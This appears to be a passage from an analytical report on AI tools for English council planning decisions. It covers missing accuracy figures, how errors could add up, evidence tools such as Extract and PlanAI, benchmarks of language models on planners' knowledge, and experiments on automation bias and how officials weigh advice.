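The time saved isn't evidence of rubber-stamping either, because officers spend a lot of time searching old files and can give that up without examining the proposal any less carefully. To check whether they are still as careful, a council would need to record how officers spent their time before and after the tool arrived, and whether they still caught mistakes.

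### The figures that are missing

Neither the June announcements from the government, DeepMind and Faculty nor Blake's account of the pilots gives figures for how often the tool's recommendations are right, how often officers override them, how many of the resulting decisions applicants appeal, or how many of the tool's errors officers miss.

A council needs separate accuracy figures for applications that deserve approval and those that deserve refusal. If 90% of householder applications deserve approval, a tool that always recommended approval would be 90% accurate overall but wrong about every application that the council should refuse.

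It also needs to decide what counts as a mistake. An officer can check on a map whether a house is in a conservation area, but two competent officers may disagree about whether an extension is too bulky. A fair test would have two officers independently decide the same sample of applications without seeing the tool's recommendations. If they disagreed in 8% of cases, it would be unreasonable to count every disagreement with the tool as the tool's error.

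An override rate would mean little unless the council also knew what officers did before accepting a recommendation. Larter and Thacker say the prototype records each step of its own work to create an audit trail. If it also recorded officers' clicks, a council could see how often they approved an extension without opening the drawings. That would reveal the weak form of automation bias but not the strong form, in which an officer opens the drawings and still defers to the tool.

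Appeals reveal some wrong refusals but few wrong approvals, because neighbours can't appeal. They are also slow, and DeepMind announced PlanAssist about six months after the trials began, too early for appeals to show much about the tool. An inspector who allows an appeal may have weighed the same facts differently, so a successful appeal doesn't prove that the officer or the tool made a mistake.

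To measure how many errors officers miss, a council has to know where the errors are. It could ask experienced officers to re-examine a random sample of approved applications without seeing the original recommendation. It could also include a few deliberately flawed drafts among test cases and count how many the officers catch. These checks would use some of the time the tool saves, but without them a council can't tell whether its officers are correcting the tool's errors or just signing its reports.

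### How errors could add up

There are enough applications for a modest error rate to matter. The following calculation illustrates this with assumed error rates and does not estimate how well the tool performs.

Councils in England receive around 350,000 planning applications a year, according to the press release, and nearly 70% of them, or about 245,000, are householder applications. Maltby and Leow give a lower total of 326,200, which would put householder applications at about 228,000. If the tool handled all 245,000 and 5% of its recommendations were wrong, officers would receive 12,250 wrong recommendations a year. If they caught half of them, about 6,000 wrong decisions would remain.

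Maltby and Leow count 317 councils, so this comes to about 19 wrong decisions per council each year, or one or two a month. A council could easily overlook so few, particularly if most were approvals that only a neighbour had reason to complain about.

The calculation assumes that officers never override a correct recommendation. In practice they sometimes will, and review improves the results only if officers correct more errors than they introduce. Here, they would have to wrongly override fewer than about 2.6% of the correct recommendations. The doctors in the skin study by Chanda and colleagues wrongly overrode a much larger share. If officers caught errors and overrode correct recommendations at the same rates as those doctors, they would miss about 8,100 of the tool's errors and add more than 23,000 of their own. Planning officers reviewing a draft report may behave quite differently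 from doctors answering questions about skin conditions, which is a good reason to measure what officers do.

Whether 6,000 wrong decisions would be an improvement depends on the number officers would make without the tool, and the announcements give no error rate for unaided officers. The tool would reduce mistakes only if officers alone get more than 2.5% of householder decisions wrong. At 5%, they make about 12,000 wrong decisions a year, and the tool would halve that number. At 1%, they make about 2,500, and the tool would more than double it. So a council can't judge the tool by its mistakes, including an embarrassing wrong approval, without knowing how often officers made mistakes before.

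The tool might also misinterpret one council's policy on dormer windows in every application. It therefore matters how well models know local rules, and tests of planners' knowledge give some evidence on this.

### Tools that prepare evidence

Councils also use AI tools that organise information without recommending a decision. One of them, Extract, converts old planning documents and maps, some with handwritten notes, into digital data. The government's applied AI team, the Incubator for AI, developed Extract, and every council in England has had access to it since June 2026. The government expects it to save the average council around 255 hours of manual work, roughly seven weeks of one officer's time.

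An officer can check Extract's output more directly than a recommendation. If Extract draws the boundary of a conservation area, she can compare it with the original map. According to MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026), planning and mapping officers' expertise remains central to the process, and the Incubator for AI has published a full evaluation of the tool. The June announcements about Augmented Planning Decisions mention no comparable evaluation.

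Extract's mistakes could still affect decisions. If it left three houses outside a conservation area and the officer didn't notice, every later application for those houses would start from a wrong map. Augmented Planning Decisions might recommend approval because it found no constraint, and an officer who checked the recommendation against the same map would find no discrepancy. The government plans to use Extract to help build national datasets of conservation areas, protected trees and places where owners have lost some of their usual rights to build without applying. Many later decisions will rely on this data, so it is worth checking carefully.

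PlanAI, another evidence tool, groups and summarises the comments that people send when a council prepares its local plan. After a first pilot in Greater Cambridge, the ministry paid £45,000 to test it with five more authorities, according to MHCLG's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026). MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports efficiency gains of around 90% across the participating authorities. Many of these authorities agreed that the tool helped to summarise responses.

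In Greater Cambridge's latest consultation, people could opt out of having AI summarise their comments. Around 5% did, and officers analysed those comments by hand. This respects people's wish to have a person read their comments, but it doesn't test the AI summaries of everyone else's. Officers could check these summaries by reading a random sample of the original comments and looking for points the AI left out, such as a single warning about flooding.

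Milton Keynes has tried a tool from the company Valon that helps staff check that applications are complete before anyone assesses them. Officers reported doing this 60–80% faster, with the largest savings on complex cases, according to the Local Government Association's *Milton Keynes City Council and Valon*. That figure covers only one step, so it isn't comparable with DeepMind's 58%, but it suggests that councils could save a good deal of time without asking an AI system for a decision.

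A council could therefore keep the document checks, policy searches and summaries, and hide the recommendation until the officer has recorded her own. This would protect her independence, though the trial by Everett and colleagues suggests it might not make her decisions more accurate. The 12 new councils could test this by showing some officers only the evidence and others the recommendation as well. Experienced planners could then assess the decisions without knowing which officers had seen the recommendation.

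### Support and criticism

Ministers present the tool as a way to give officers time for more skilled work. Ian Murray, the minister for data and modern digital government, said it would relieve them of administrative work without replacing their judgement. Matthew Pennycook, the housing and planning minister, expects quicker and better decisions, but the published trial result is only about speed.

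Barnet Council, one of the three test sites, is also enthusiastic. Naisha Polaine, its executive director for growth, said the tool could save significant time by collecting information, making a provisional assessment and drafting the foundations of a report. Planners who have begun testing it told MHCLG that it could improve their efficiency and job satisfaction. These are early impressions from councils that volunteered, so other councils may be less keen.

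Professional bodies have been supportive but less specific about recommendations. The chair of the Planning Officers Society welcomed the June announcement, but his detailed praise was for Extract. Chris Williamson, president of the Royal Institute of British Architects, supported the experiment provided that architects and planners maintain human oversight. He also cited his institute's research, in which 80% of practices reported significant delays from planning backlogs and more than 10% had abandoned projects. A council that rejected a useful tool out of caution would leave applicants with those delays.

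The Planning Inspectorate, which decides appeals, is advising the ministry on how the tool handles policies, precedents and constraints. Graham Stallwood, its interim chief executive, said the inspectorate's guidance on AI supports human control and makes people responsible for the information that AI generates. He said the inspectorate would keep reviewing this guidance as it learns how the technology affects casework.

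Most of these comments appeared in government announcements, which are unlikely to contain strong criticism. MHCLG acknowledges that planners and the public have concerns about AI in public services. The London Assembly, which scrutinises the Mayor of London, has begun a more independent inquiry. Its Planning and Regeneration Committee is investigating how planners in the capital use AI (London Assembly, *How is AI being used in planning in London?*). In November 2026 the committee said it would continue this work (London Assembly, *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs*). It could usefully ask Barnet and Camden, both London boroughs, for their override rates and for examples of errors that officers caught.

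### Whether officers have time to check

Staff shortages are the main reason for buying such a tool, and they also make the tool harder to supervise. The union UNISON found that one in ten council planning posts in England was vacant in June 2026 (reported in Eichler, *Planning staff shortages threaten 1.5 million homes target, warns union*, 2026). In research by the engineering consultancy AtkinsRéalis, 69% of respondents named councils' limited resources as the main cause of planning delays (reported in Eichler, *Resource shortages blamed for planning delays*, 2026).

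In her foreword to MHCLG's *Planning Skills and Capacity Survey 2026* (2026), the chief planner, Joanna Averley, says that the average department has grown and that keeping staff has become somewhat easier. But recruitment problems remain widespread, skills gaps still affect services, and important specialist and senior posts remain under pressure. The shortage of senior officers matters because a senior officer often approves a case officer's recommendation, and may be the only other person who could notice that the case officer has relied too heavily on the tool.

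Government-backed programmes have also recruited 420 planners, according to Designing Buildings' *National Scheme of Delegation* (2026). That is a little over one per council on average. The recruits should ease the workload, but those who start their careers by editing AI drafts may get less practice on householder cases, which are good to learn on because they are small and plentiful.

How carefully officers review the tool's recommendations will depend largely on management. If the tool saves an officer two hours per application and her manager gives her twice as many applications, she may have no more time to check each one than before. A council that wants real review could set aside part of the saved time for site visits and audits, though it would then report smaller efficiency gains.

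### Fewer decisions for councillors

The national scheme of delegation, which leaves every householder application to officers, came into force on 31 October 2026, the day DeepMind announced PlanAssist. According to Maidstone Borough Council's *Planning changes coming into force from 31 October*, councillors and parish councils there can no longer "call in" an application (ask for the committee to decide it). Residents can still comment, and officers must still take relevant comments into account.

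Officers already made 96% of planning decisions, so the scheme changes who decides in only a small share of cases. But councillors probably called in the more disputed home extensions, where a second view was most useful. A neighbour who thinks an officer has accepted a poor recommendation can no longer ask a councillor to bring the case to committee.

The Local Government Association, which represents councils, fears that the scheme will weaken the democratic role of planning committees (Eichler, 2026, *LGA urges earlier review of planning rules over democratic concerns*). County council leaders have warned that new planning rules could weaken communities' voices and give developers more power (Eichler, 2026, *Councils warn planning reforms will hand more power to developers*). These objections are to the planning reforms, not to AI. The government argues that the scheme gives applicants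 more certainty and lets councillors concentrate on the most significant developments, which is reasonable if officers handle routine cases well.

The government has promised to review the scheme in 2028, while the association wants a review in 2027. The earlier date would also make it easier to judge the AI tool. If the tool reaches councils across England in 2027, reviewers in 2028 may struggle to tell whether a change in approvals or complaints came from the tool or from the loss of committee decisions. Councils that record approvals and complaints from now on would have a baseline for comparison.

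## Tests of language models on planners' professional knowledge

A council that relies on an LLM's recommendations needs to know how well the model understands planning. Urban Planning Bench tests this with 405 questions in Chinese and American versions. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on it in *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, but drew a stronger conclusion than their scores support. They concluded that LLMs are good at broad analysis but unreliable on local rules and on conflicts between values, and that these weaknesses probably reflect the nature of planning itself.

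### The questions and the scoring

The questions cover four areas. Principles covers theories of how cities grow and work. Cross-disciplinary integration draws on fields such as transport, ecology and public health. Governance covers law, regulation and public participation. Practice covers making and carrying out plans, including negotiating with the people affected.

Deng and colleagues drew on China's exam for registered planners, preparation material for the American certification exam, and graduate courses. When a question depended on a Chinese institution, such as a particular permit, they substituted the nearest American equivalent. An LLM helped draft the scenarios, and five experts reviewed them.

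Each area has questions at five levels adapted from Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank kinds of thinking from recall to judgement. The question format changes with the level.

| Level | What the model had to do | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Pick the one correct statement | What central place theory emphasises about how towns and cities divide up functions | 89.6% |
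| Understand | Pick every correct statement | Which statements about the history of planning are correct | 55.3% |
| Apply | Work through a scenario | How an industrial city that has used up its resources could move towards services | 76.2% |
| Analyse | Judge whether a claim is true | Whether towns typically develop without planning guidance | 81.8% |
| Evaluate | Supply a missing term | The name for a city structure with several loosely connected centres ("multiple nuclei model") | 37.9% |

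The four areas differed much less. Models averaged 69.3% on cross-disciplinary integration, 68.8% on governance, 67.6% on principles and 65.6% on practice.

An LLM marked the answers at the Remember, Understand and Apply levels, using a written marking scheme that covered the reasoning as well as the answer. A panel of five planning experts assessed the other two levels. Deng and colleagues compared the LLM's marks with the panel's on 60 questions, trying nine versions of the LLM's instructions. The best version gave a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean that the LLM and the panel ranked the answers in the same order. This is moderate agreement, and it is probably slightly overstated because it comes from the best of nine versions.

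### Did models really do better on analysis than on recall?

Deng and colleagues found that models scored highest on factual recall, although they write in their summary that models were more robust on analysis than on recall and integrative judgement. Scores dropped surprisingly at the Understand level, where models had to pick every correct statement from a list.

Deng and colleagues think this happened because LLMs store separate facts but have a weak grasp of how concepts relate. The question formats offer a simpler explanation for part of the drop. A model that guesses would get about half of the true-or-false questions right. With four options, it would get about a quarter of the single-choice questions right, but only about one in fifteen of the questions that require selecting every correct statement and no others.

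A rough correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. If c is the chance of guessing correctly, the share of answers it knows is (score − c) ÷ (1 − c). This gives 86% for Remember, 64% for Analyse and 52% for Understand. The gap between Analyse and Understand falls from 26.5 percentage points to about 12. The correction also assumes four options and no partial marks, so the exact figures may be off. Deng and colleagues report that the pattern persists after they adjust for how difficult experts found each question, but that adjustment doesn't remove the difference in format.

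A more serious problem is that the questions at the Evaluate level ask for a technical term, although Deng and colleagues treat this level as the most direct test of *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. A planner could forget the phrase "multiple nuclei model" and still make a good decision about an out-of-town shopping centre. The average of 37.9% is therefore weak evidence about judgement.

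The evidence that models have particular trouble applying rules is also weak. Scores on governance questions fell from 93.3% at the Remember level to 76.3% at the Apply level, which Deng and colleagues attribute to models inventing regulations. But the governance score at the Apply level was almost the same as the 76.2% average for Apply questions across all four areas.

Some of the paper's conclusions may have been based on uncorrected figures. A chart in the paper compares "original findings" with "verified data". Scores for the four areas originally ranged from 48.2% to 72.4%. After correction they ranged from 65.6% to 69.3%, and the score for practice had risen by 17.4 points. A large weakness in practice would be consistent with the original figures, but there is little weakness in the corrected ones.

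Deng and colleagues also give no scores for human planners, so we can't tell from their test whether an LLM would do worse on it than the officer who would check its work. *Urban planning in the era of large language models* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does compare LLMs with human planners, using questions from a professional qualification exam. The largest version of Qwen2, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, outperformed the top 10% of human planners on difficult questions about planning concepts. It is larger than any of the open models in Urban Planning Bench but older than many of them. Exam questions cover only a narrow part of a planner's work, though, and doing well on them doesn't show that a model can assess a site.

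### Four kinds of failure

Deng and colleagues also examined the models' reasoning and described four ways it went wrong. They call invented regulations the most frequent error, but they give only examples, without counts.

A model may state a requirement that doesn't exist, often by mixing rules from different places or periods. For example, a draft report might cite a "Policy H7" requiring 21 metres between facing windows when the council's plan has no such policy. The precise number makes the error look authoritative, and an officer who doesn't know the plan well may not question it.

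Deng and colleagues offer a weaker example. Models had to judge whether towns often grow spontaneously, without clear planning guidance. The expected answer was "false", because Chinese policy guides how towns develop. A very small Qwen model wrongly answered "true", but it didn't invent a regulation. The English question also refers to "general laws of urban development" and never mentions China, so it may have been unclear which country's policies mattered. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku all answered correctly.

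One list of statements included the claim that medieval European cities developed on the basis of functional zoning, which assigns housing, industry and other uses to separate areas. Medieval cities mostly grew piecemeal, and this kind of zoning is a modern planning practice. Claude Haiku rejected the claim, but Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o-mini accepted it. Planning officers are unlikely to need medieval history, but similar confusion could matter if a model treated a house in a conservation area as a listed building, since different controls apply to each.

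Deng and colleagues found that models typically avoided making a judgement when values conflicted. In cases such as a landowner's request for a zoning exception that would allow affordable homes but change a neighbourhood's character, the models listed the relevant factors and then concluded that the decision "should balance all stakeholder interests", which the official would already know.

Whether a model gives a definite answer depends partly on how developers train and instruct it, since England's planning tool recommends a decision on each home extension. But a definite answer may be worse than an evasive one, because the official may not notice that the model has put housing ahead of neighbourhood character. The model would be more useful if it explained which option follows from each priority and left the choice to the official.

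The models judged local circumstances poorly. When they evaluated how a city was updating its plan, they mentioned the right considerations and cited suitable literature, but the panel said they lacked the "professional sense" that comes from experience of community politics and of plans that never get built. An experienced officer may know, for instance, that the owner of the largest housing site has promised every year since 2011 to start building, without starting.

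A newly hired planner wouldn't know about the landowner either, but could ask a colleague. So some of what the panel called practical wisdom may be unrecorded information, which a department could put in the file. The panel's impression is also hard to assess without answers from human planners for comparison, preferably mixed with the models' answers so that the experts didn't know which were which.

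### Are these weaknesses permanent?

Deng and colleagues argue that the main weaknesses are "structural" because of what planning involves. The same rule can mean different things in different places, and rules change after a model's training ends. Values conflict, and a decision gets part of its legitimacy from a public process in which a model takes no part. They accept that LLMs will become suitable for more tasks, but expect people to continue interpreting regulations, making value judgements and devising strategies for carrying out plans.

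Results from the models Deng and colleagues tested can't establish this. Twenty-two of the 25 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Twelve of those came from the Qwen family, and the rest included small versions of Llama, Gemma, GLM, Yi and DeepSeek. The other three were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheaper, faster models in their developers' ranges. All 25 came out between October 2023 and October 2025. Deng and colleagues had a sensible reason for the choice, since a planning department with confidential data may want to run a model on its own computers, and they acknowledge that leading models would probably score higher. Much stronger models have appeared since, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which Okumura used in a 2026 study of causal caution.

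Even among the older models, the supposed weaknesses varied widely. On the American questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88.9% at the Understand level and 82.7% at the Evaluate level, while the smallest Qwen model scored 8.6% and 19.8%. The low averages are poor evidence that language models can never learn this part of planning, since a cheap model from 2025 scored above 80% at both levels. Gemini's scores don't prove that it had good judgement, however, because the questions hardly test judgement.

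Gemini averaged 47.2% on the Chinese questions and 91.1% on the American ones. Deng and colleagues attribute gaps like this to training data. They found that the eight models from American developers scored an average of 13.6 points higher on American questions, while Chinese models did about equally well on both. But three models account for most of that advantage, and the other five have an average advantage of only about 3 points. On Chinese recall questions, Gemini scored 40.7%, while the smallest Qwen model scored 65.4%. A technical problem, such as the marker failing to read Gemini's answers, seems at least as likely an explanation for Gemini's low scores as a lack of knowledge.

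More importantly for a council in England, none of the questions concern English planning. A model could know American zoning well and still misunderstand how an English planning officer weighs a local plan against other considerations.

### What looking things up can fix

Deng and colleagues describe no search tools, so the models seem to have answered from memory. Planning officers look up policies in the local plan, and a planning tool can do the same through retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. A council needs to know how often a model applies the correct policy once it has the text, which a test from memory doesn't measure.

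A small German test suggests that local data sometimes helps. *EcoScapes* (2025) reports ratings of AI advice on climate adaptation for the small town of Roßtal and the much larger city of Erlangen, with and without a system that supplied local information. There were five ratings for each place, on a scale up to 5. In Roßtal, the system raised the average rating for relevance from 3.0 to 4.8. In Erlangen it brought no clear improvement, perhaps because the model's training data already covered the larger city better. Ratings for correctness fell slightly in both, from 5.0 to 4.8 in Roßtal and from 5.0 to 4.4 in Erlangen. Five ratings are too few for firm conclusions, but extra documents can introduce errors.

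Retrieval also has to find the right document. A model might use last year's draft plan instead of the adopted one, or miss a recent appeal decision that changed how inspectors read a policy. An officer can check for these errors if the tool shows the source text and its date.

Sometimes a model lacks criteria as well as facts. *Can a Large Language Model Assess Urban Design Quality?* (2025) had models use photographs to rate how safe and pleasant streets were for walking. The version without experts' criteria gave more favourable scores than the three versions that had some expert knowledge. It also ranked the streets differently, and the street it rated least safe was near the middle in the other versions' rankings. A department can give a model criteria like these as easily as it can give it a map.

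Someone still has to choose the criteria, since a disabled resident, a parent with a pushchair and a shopkeeper may want different things from the same street. Where the local plan already sets priorities, retrieval can add them to the model's prompt. Retrieval can't help when the plan supports both solar panels and preserving historic roofs but doesn't say which matters more. A department can then test whether rewording the prompt changes the model's recommendation, but even a consistent recommendation involves a choice between values.

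Deng and colleagues are probably right that some decisions will remain with people, though not for the reason their scores suggest. Better models with access to the right documents may well come to interpret regulations more reliably than most officers, but councillors would still have to decide what the regulations should achieve.

### Ecological assessments of urban areas

Checking may also be necessary for work that looks mostly factual, such as ecological assessments, which planners use to understand what plants, animals and habitats an area has and how development might affect them. Richards, Worden and Lavorel (2026) reach this conclusion in *Generative artificial intelligence use in automated urban ecological assessments requires substantial human oversight*.

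For Landcare Research's *Automated urban ecological assessments*, a dataset that appears to come from the same project, researchers wrote code that sent a series of prompts to a model and assembled the answers into a report on each urban area. People wrote the methods and references sections, which was sensible because LLMs can invent references and the researchers already knew which methods they had used.

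The dataset also includes approximate salaries for ecologists in cities around the world, presumably to compare the cost of automated and human reports. It contains survey questions but not the replies, so readers can't tell how often experts agreed with the model. An agreement rate would help a planning department decide how much checking counts as "substantial". Automation could save a lot of money if ecologists correct one sentence in each report, but it may save very little if they have to repeat the fieldwork. The AI responses date from 2024, so the error rate would probably be different now.

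A newer model would still leave out a bat roost that nobody has recorded. An ecologist who only read the report wouldn't find the roost either, so adequate oversight might require a site visit at dusk. In a review, Ammar and Sharma describe a related difficulty in applied ecology, where AI systems increasingly produce alerts and priorities that are close to decisions, but experts have reached only limited agreement on how to interpret or act on them.

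### Delegating by type of task

Deng and colleagues propose that planners decide what to delegate to an LLM according to the task. An LLM could carry out literature reviews and initial environmental scans and draft alternative scenarios, with ordinary professional review. For tasks that apply knowledge to a particular place, it could write a first draft, which a planner would check against authoritative sources and revise substantially. Planners would not delegate the interpretation of regulations, value judgements or strategies for carrying out a plan.

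Their test for the easier tasks is whether reviewing the model's work takes less effort than doing it from scratch. This is practical, but it leaves out the harm from errors the reviewer misses, such as an environmental scan's omission of a flooded culvert. A department could delegate the scan to the model and still ask an officer to search independently for the few hazards that would change the decision.

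MAV's *Use case library for AI in planning for councils* (2025), published by the Municipal Association of Victoria in Australia for companies that sell software to councils, works through the same idea in more detail. It suggests that AI could check whether applications are complete, calculate fees, send cases to the right specialists and draft reports. It also rules out five uses:

- complex interpretation of policy
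- final decisions on whether an objection is valid
- replacing consultation meetings and mediation
- final quality checks on reports
- final planning decisions and discretionary judgements

The ban on using AI for final quality checks is useful because an understaffed department might be tempted to have one model approve another's report. MAV supports using AI partly because planners interpret the same rules differently and overlook less common ones. It allows an AI system to compare an application with the planning rules and produce a baseline assessment if the council has identified which rules are simple enough and a planner validates the assessment.

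Nicole Bennetts, a representative of the Planning Institute of Australia, made a similar distinction when she told the ABC that AI could help with low-risk development assessments that need only a yes-or-no conclusion, but that more subjective decisions need a person (Yussuf, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Could Help Plan Cities, but There Are Downsides*). However, a yes-or-no question can still require judgement. For example, nobody can measure whether an extension harms the character of the street in the way they can measure whether it is more than three metres deep. A council would do better to ask whether the rule and the facts determine the answer.

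Bennetts also warned that a model trained on past decisions won't reflect new climate projections. A council can supply the projections, but it also has to decide how much they should change its policy on building near rivers. Until it does, a model that copies past approvals will keep applying the old policy.

Some in the industry want to delegate much more to AI. In *Planning approvals ripe for AI overhaul* (2025), Australia's Housing Industry Association says AI could assess applications for state significant development and provide a recommendation "before a human needs to get involved". These are some of the largest and most complex projects, so this is nearly the opposite of starting with simple cases. The association has a fair point about scarce planners and the cost of delay, but officers would start from the AI's recommendation instead of their own view, and large projects tend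 to involve many conflicts between values. New South Wales is using AI more cautiously for larger projects. According to the NSW Department of Planning's *NSW takes the lead on adoption of Artificial Intelligence in planning*, AI does more of the routine work while a person makes the final decision.

Researchers who are optimistic about LLMs also tend to describe them as assistants. Zheng and colleagues propose a process in which LLMs suggest ideas for a site, image models turn them into layouts, and simulated residents test how people might use the place. Planners would revise the results at each stage and correct biases towards the regions that appear most often in training data. Xinyu Fu and colleagues go further, suggesting in a paper summarised in Scimex's *Chatbots could aid urban planning, researchers say* that LLMs trained on ethical and professional standards might eventually help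 resolve disputes. A model might help neighbours understand each other's objections, but MAV would not let it replace the meeting.

Writers for the American Planning Association are more worried about what happens to planners who delegate to AI. In *AI and Knowledge Work*, a May 2026 blog post for the association, Maisie Westerfield describes research in which people who used generative AI more often paid less critical attention to their tasks. Most people overestimated how well they had done with AI, and those who knew more about AI judged their own performance even less accurately. People who were confident in their own abilities examined AI's answers more critically. These are correlations, so they don't show that AI weakened anyone's thinking, but they suggest that a course on how LLMs work may not be enough to make a good reviewer. Westerfield favours tools that ask planners challenging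 questions instead of just correcting their work.

A year earlier, in the American Planning Association's *Ethics of AI-Enhanced Planning*, Grant Holub-Moorman recommended regular ethics audits because models can repeat biases in historical data. His example is an AI system that identifies areas for redevelopment and speeds up the displacement of existing residents.

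## Experiments on how far people follow advice in public-sector tasks

To learn how planners will respond when a model disagrees with them, which a test of planning knowledge can't show, researchers give people a task, record their first answer, show them advice and measure how much their answer changes. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) used this method with 69 people who played city managers in an online game as part of a university course.

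In each round, participants read a card about a municipal problem in finance, public health or parks. One card described earlier grant programmes, and participants had to forecast how many applications a new one would attract. They entered a first forecast, saw one or two numerical recommendations and then entered a final forecast. Each recommendation was labelled "enterprise AI" (the city's own system), "personal AI" (an outside assistant) or "human expert". The researchers had set every number in advance, so the recommendations differed in kind only by label.

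### How much of their own forecast people kept

Liu and Sinchaisri measured the weight of advice in two ways for the rounds with one recommendation.

| Source of advice | Weight, all rounds pooled | 95% confidence interval | Weight, averaged across participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.71 | 0.44 |

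Enterprise AI ranks first on one measure and last on the other. The pooled figure gives more weight to rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast, while the average weights all rounds equally, whether the gap was ten or two hundred. The intervals overlap widely, and each label came with different tasks in a fixed order, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people trust AI more than a human expert.

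When participants saw both AI recommendations, their final forecasts put a weight of 0.37 on enterprise AI, 0.28 on personal AI and 0.35 on their own first forecast. Whether a third is too much to keep depends on how accurate everyone is. Suppose the advice counts as one source, and its errors are unrelated to the participant's. By the weighting formula given earlier, the advice deserves two-thirds of the weight when

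h² ÷ (h² + m²) = 2/3, which gives h² = 2m²

The person's error variance (the square of her typical error) must therefore be twice that of the advice, which makes her typical error about 1.4 times as large. If the LLM is typically wrong by 10 nurses, a health planner who is typically wrong by 14 should give her own estimate a third of the weight. If she is typically wrong by 20, she should give it only a fifth.

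The participants had two recommendations, though. If each has error variance v and their errors have correlation r, their average has error variance v(1 + r) ÷ 2. Keeping a third is then right when the planner's own error variance, h², equals v(1 + r). If the systems' errors are unrelated, this means she must be as accurate as each system. If they always make the same mistakes, the second system adds nothing, and her error variance must again be twice theirs. Two LLMs trained on much the same text probably fall somewhere in between, so an official who consults both shouldn't count them as two independent opinions.

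The weights of 0.35, 0.37 and 0.28 are also close to the equal weights of a simple average, which people can calculate without judging which of the three numbers is best.

In this game, participants seem to have kept too much of their first forecasts. In one later set of rounds, the average of the two AI recommendations was off by 25.0, while participants' final forecasts were off by 30.3. Their first forecasts in that part of the game were off by about 69. If the errors in the first forecasts were unrelated to those in the AI average, these figures would justify keeping only about a tenth of the first forecast. This estimate is rough because the 69 covers more rounds than the other two figures. Taking advice still helped a lot. In the first eight rounds, average error fell from 69.4 to 45.6 with advice.

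But everything relevant in the game was on the card, so no participant could have outside knowledge, such as that a clinic had closed or that a landowner never builds. Such knowledge is the best reason a real official has for trusting her own figure.

Liu and Sinchaisri also deliberately made the enterprise AI's recommendation wrong to cancel out the personal AI's error. If the right answer was 400 and the personal AI recommended 450, the enterprise AI recommended 350. Participants' average error was 24.9 with this advice and 30.3 without it, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers could cancel the error exactly only because they knew the right answers. A department should be wary of a supplier who tries this, since an officer auditing the system would find recommendations in the records that nobody had thought were right.

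### Following advice about some people and not others

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether officials follow advice more readily about some people than others, which a single average weight can't show. Their paper, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), reports three experiments from the Netherlands. The experiments took place before LLM advice was common, so the advice was a simple prediction rather than a page of fluent argument.

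In the first experiment, 605 people made a decision about teachers' jobs. They received a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the expert, and the result was the same in a second experiment with 904 people.

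Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias, but their test compares deference to a machine with deference to a person. If people trust both too much, and equally so, the comparison shows no difference. A planning officer who accepts a bad recommendation from an LLM as readily as one from a senior colleague still approves an extension that should have been refused.

The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. People were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, regardless of the prediction's source. This is called selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it matches existing beliefs.

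The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no extra deference to the algorithm, but no selective adherence either. It ran shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and used an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants might have behaved differently from the public even before the scandal. The evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from one experiment on members of the public, not on the civil servants whose decisions matter most here.

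If officials did this, it would be a serious problem, because the usual checks on automation bias would miss it. Suppose an LLM recommends refusing 100 applications in each of two neighbourhoods, and 20 of the recommendations in each are wrong. An officer with strong automation bias accepts every recommendation, which leaves 20 wrong refusals in each neighbourhood. Her manager could spot this from her override rate of zero.

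Now suppose another officer expects good applications from the richer neighbourhood and weak ones from the poorer one. She questions the recommendations for the richer neighbourhood and corrects 15 errors there, but corrects only 5 in the poorer one. Her 20 overrides halve the number of wrong refusals, but 15 of the remaining 20 affect residents of the poorer neighbourhood. Her overall override rate, 20 out of 200 recommendations, would not reveal this disparity. Nor would a fairness test of the LLM alone, because the LLM was equally accurate in both places. The council would have to compare overrides by neighbourhood and check which of them were right.

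### When disagreeing takes more work

Officials may also accept a recommendation because rejecting it takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers, who checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the figures themselves, included deliberate errors, and labelled them as coming from an AI. Half the workers could reject a figure with a click, while the rest also had to supply the correct one.

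Workers who had to supply a replacement rejected fewer figures. In terms of the review condition, the extra work lowered both the share of errors they caught and the share of correct answers they spoiled. Bengio and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of automation bias because more errors got through. But these workers' accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who only had to click, and Beck and colleagues found no clear difference after adjusting for workers' characteristics.

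If a council lets officers accept a recommendation with one click but asks them to write a paragraph to override it, they will probably make fewer good overrides as well as fewer bad ones. That could improve decisions if the LLM is very accurate, but with a mediocre one the council might do better to require a sentence of explanation for accepting a recommendation too, so that neither choice is easier.

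Workers' success at catching errors depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that required an understanding of the accounting rules. A planning officer knows the rules of her job much better than an online worker knows carbon accounting. Even so, she may more easily notice that a draft gives an extension's depth as 36 metres instead of 3.6 than that it applies the wrong test for loss of light.

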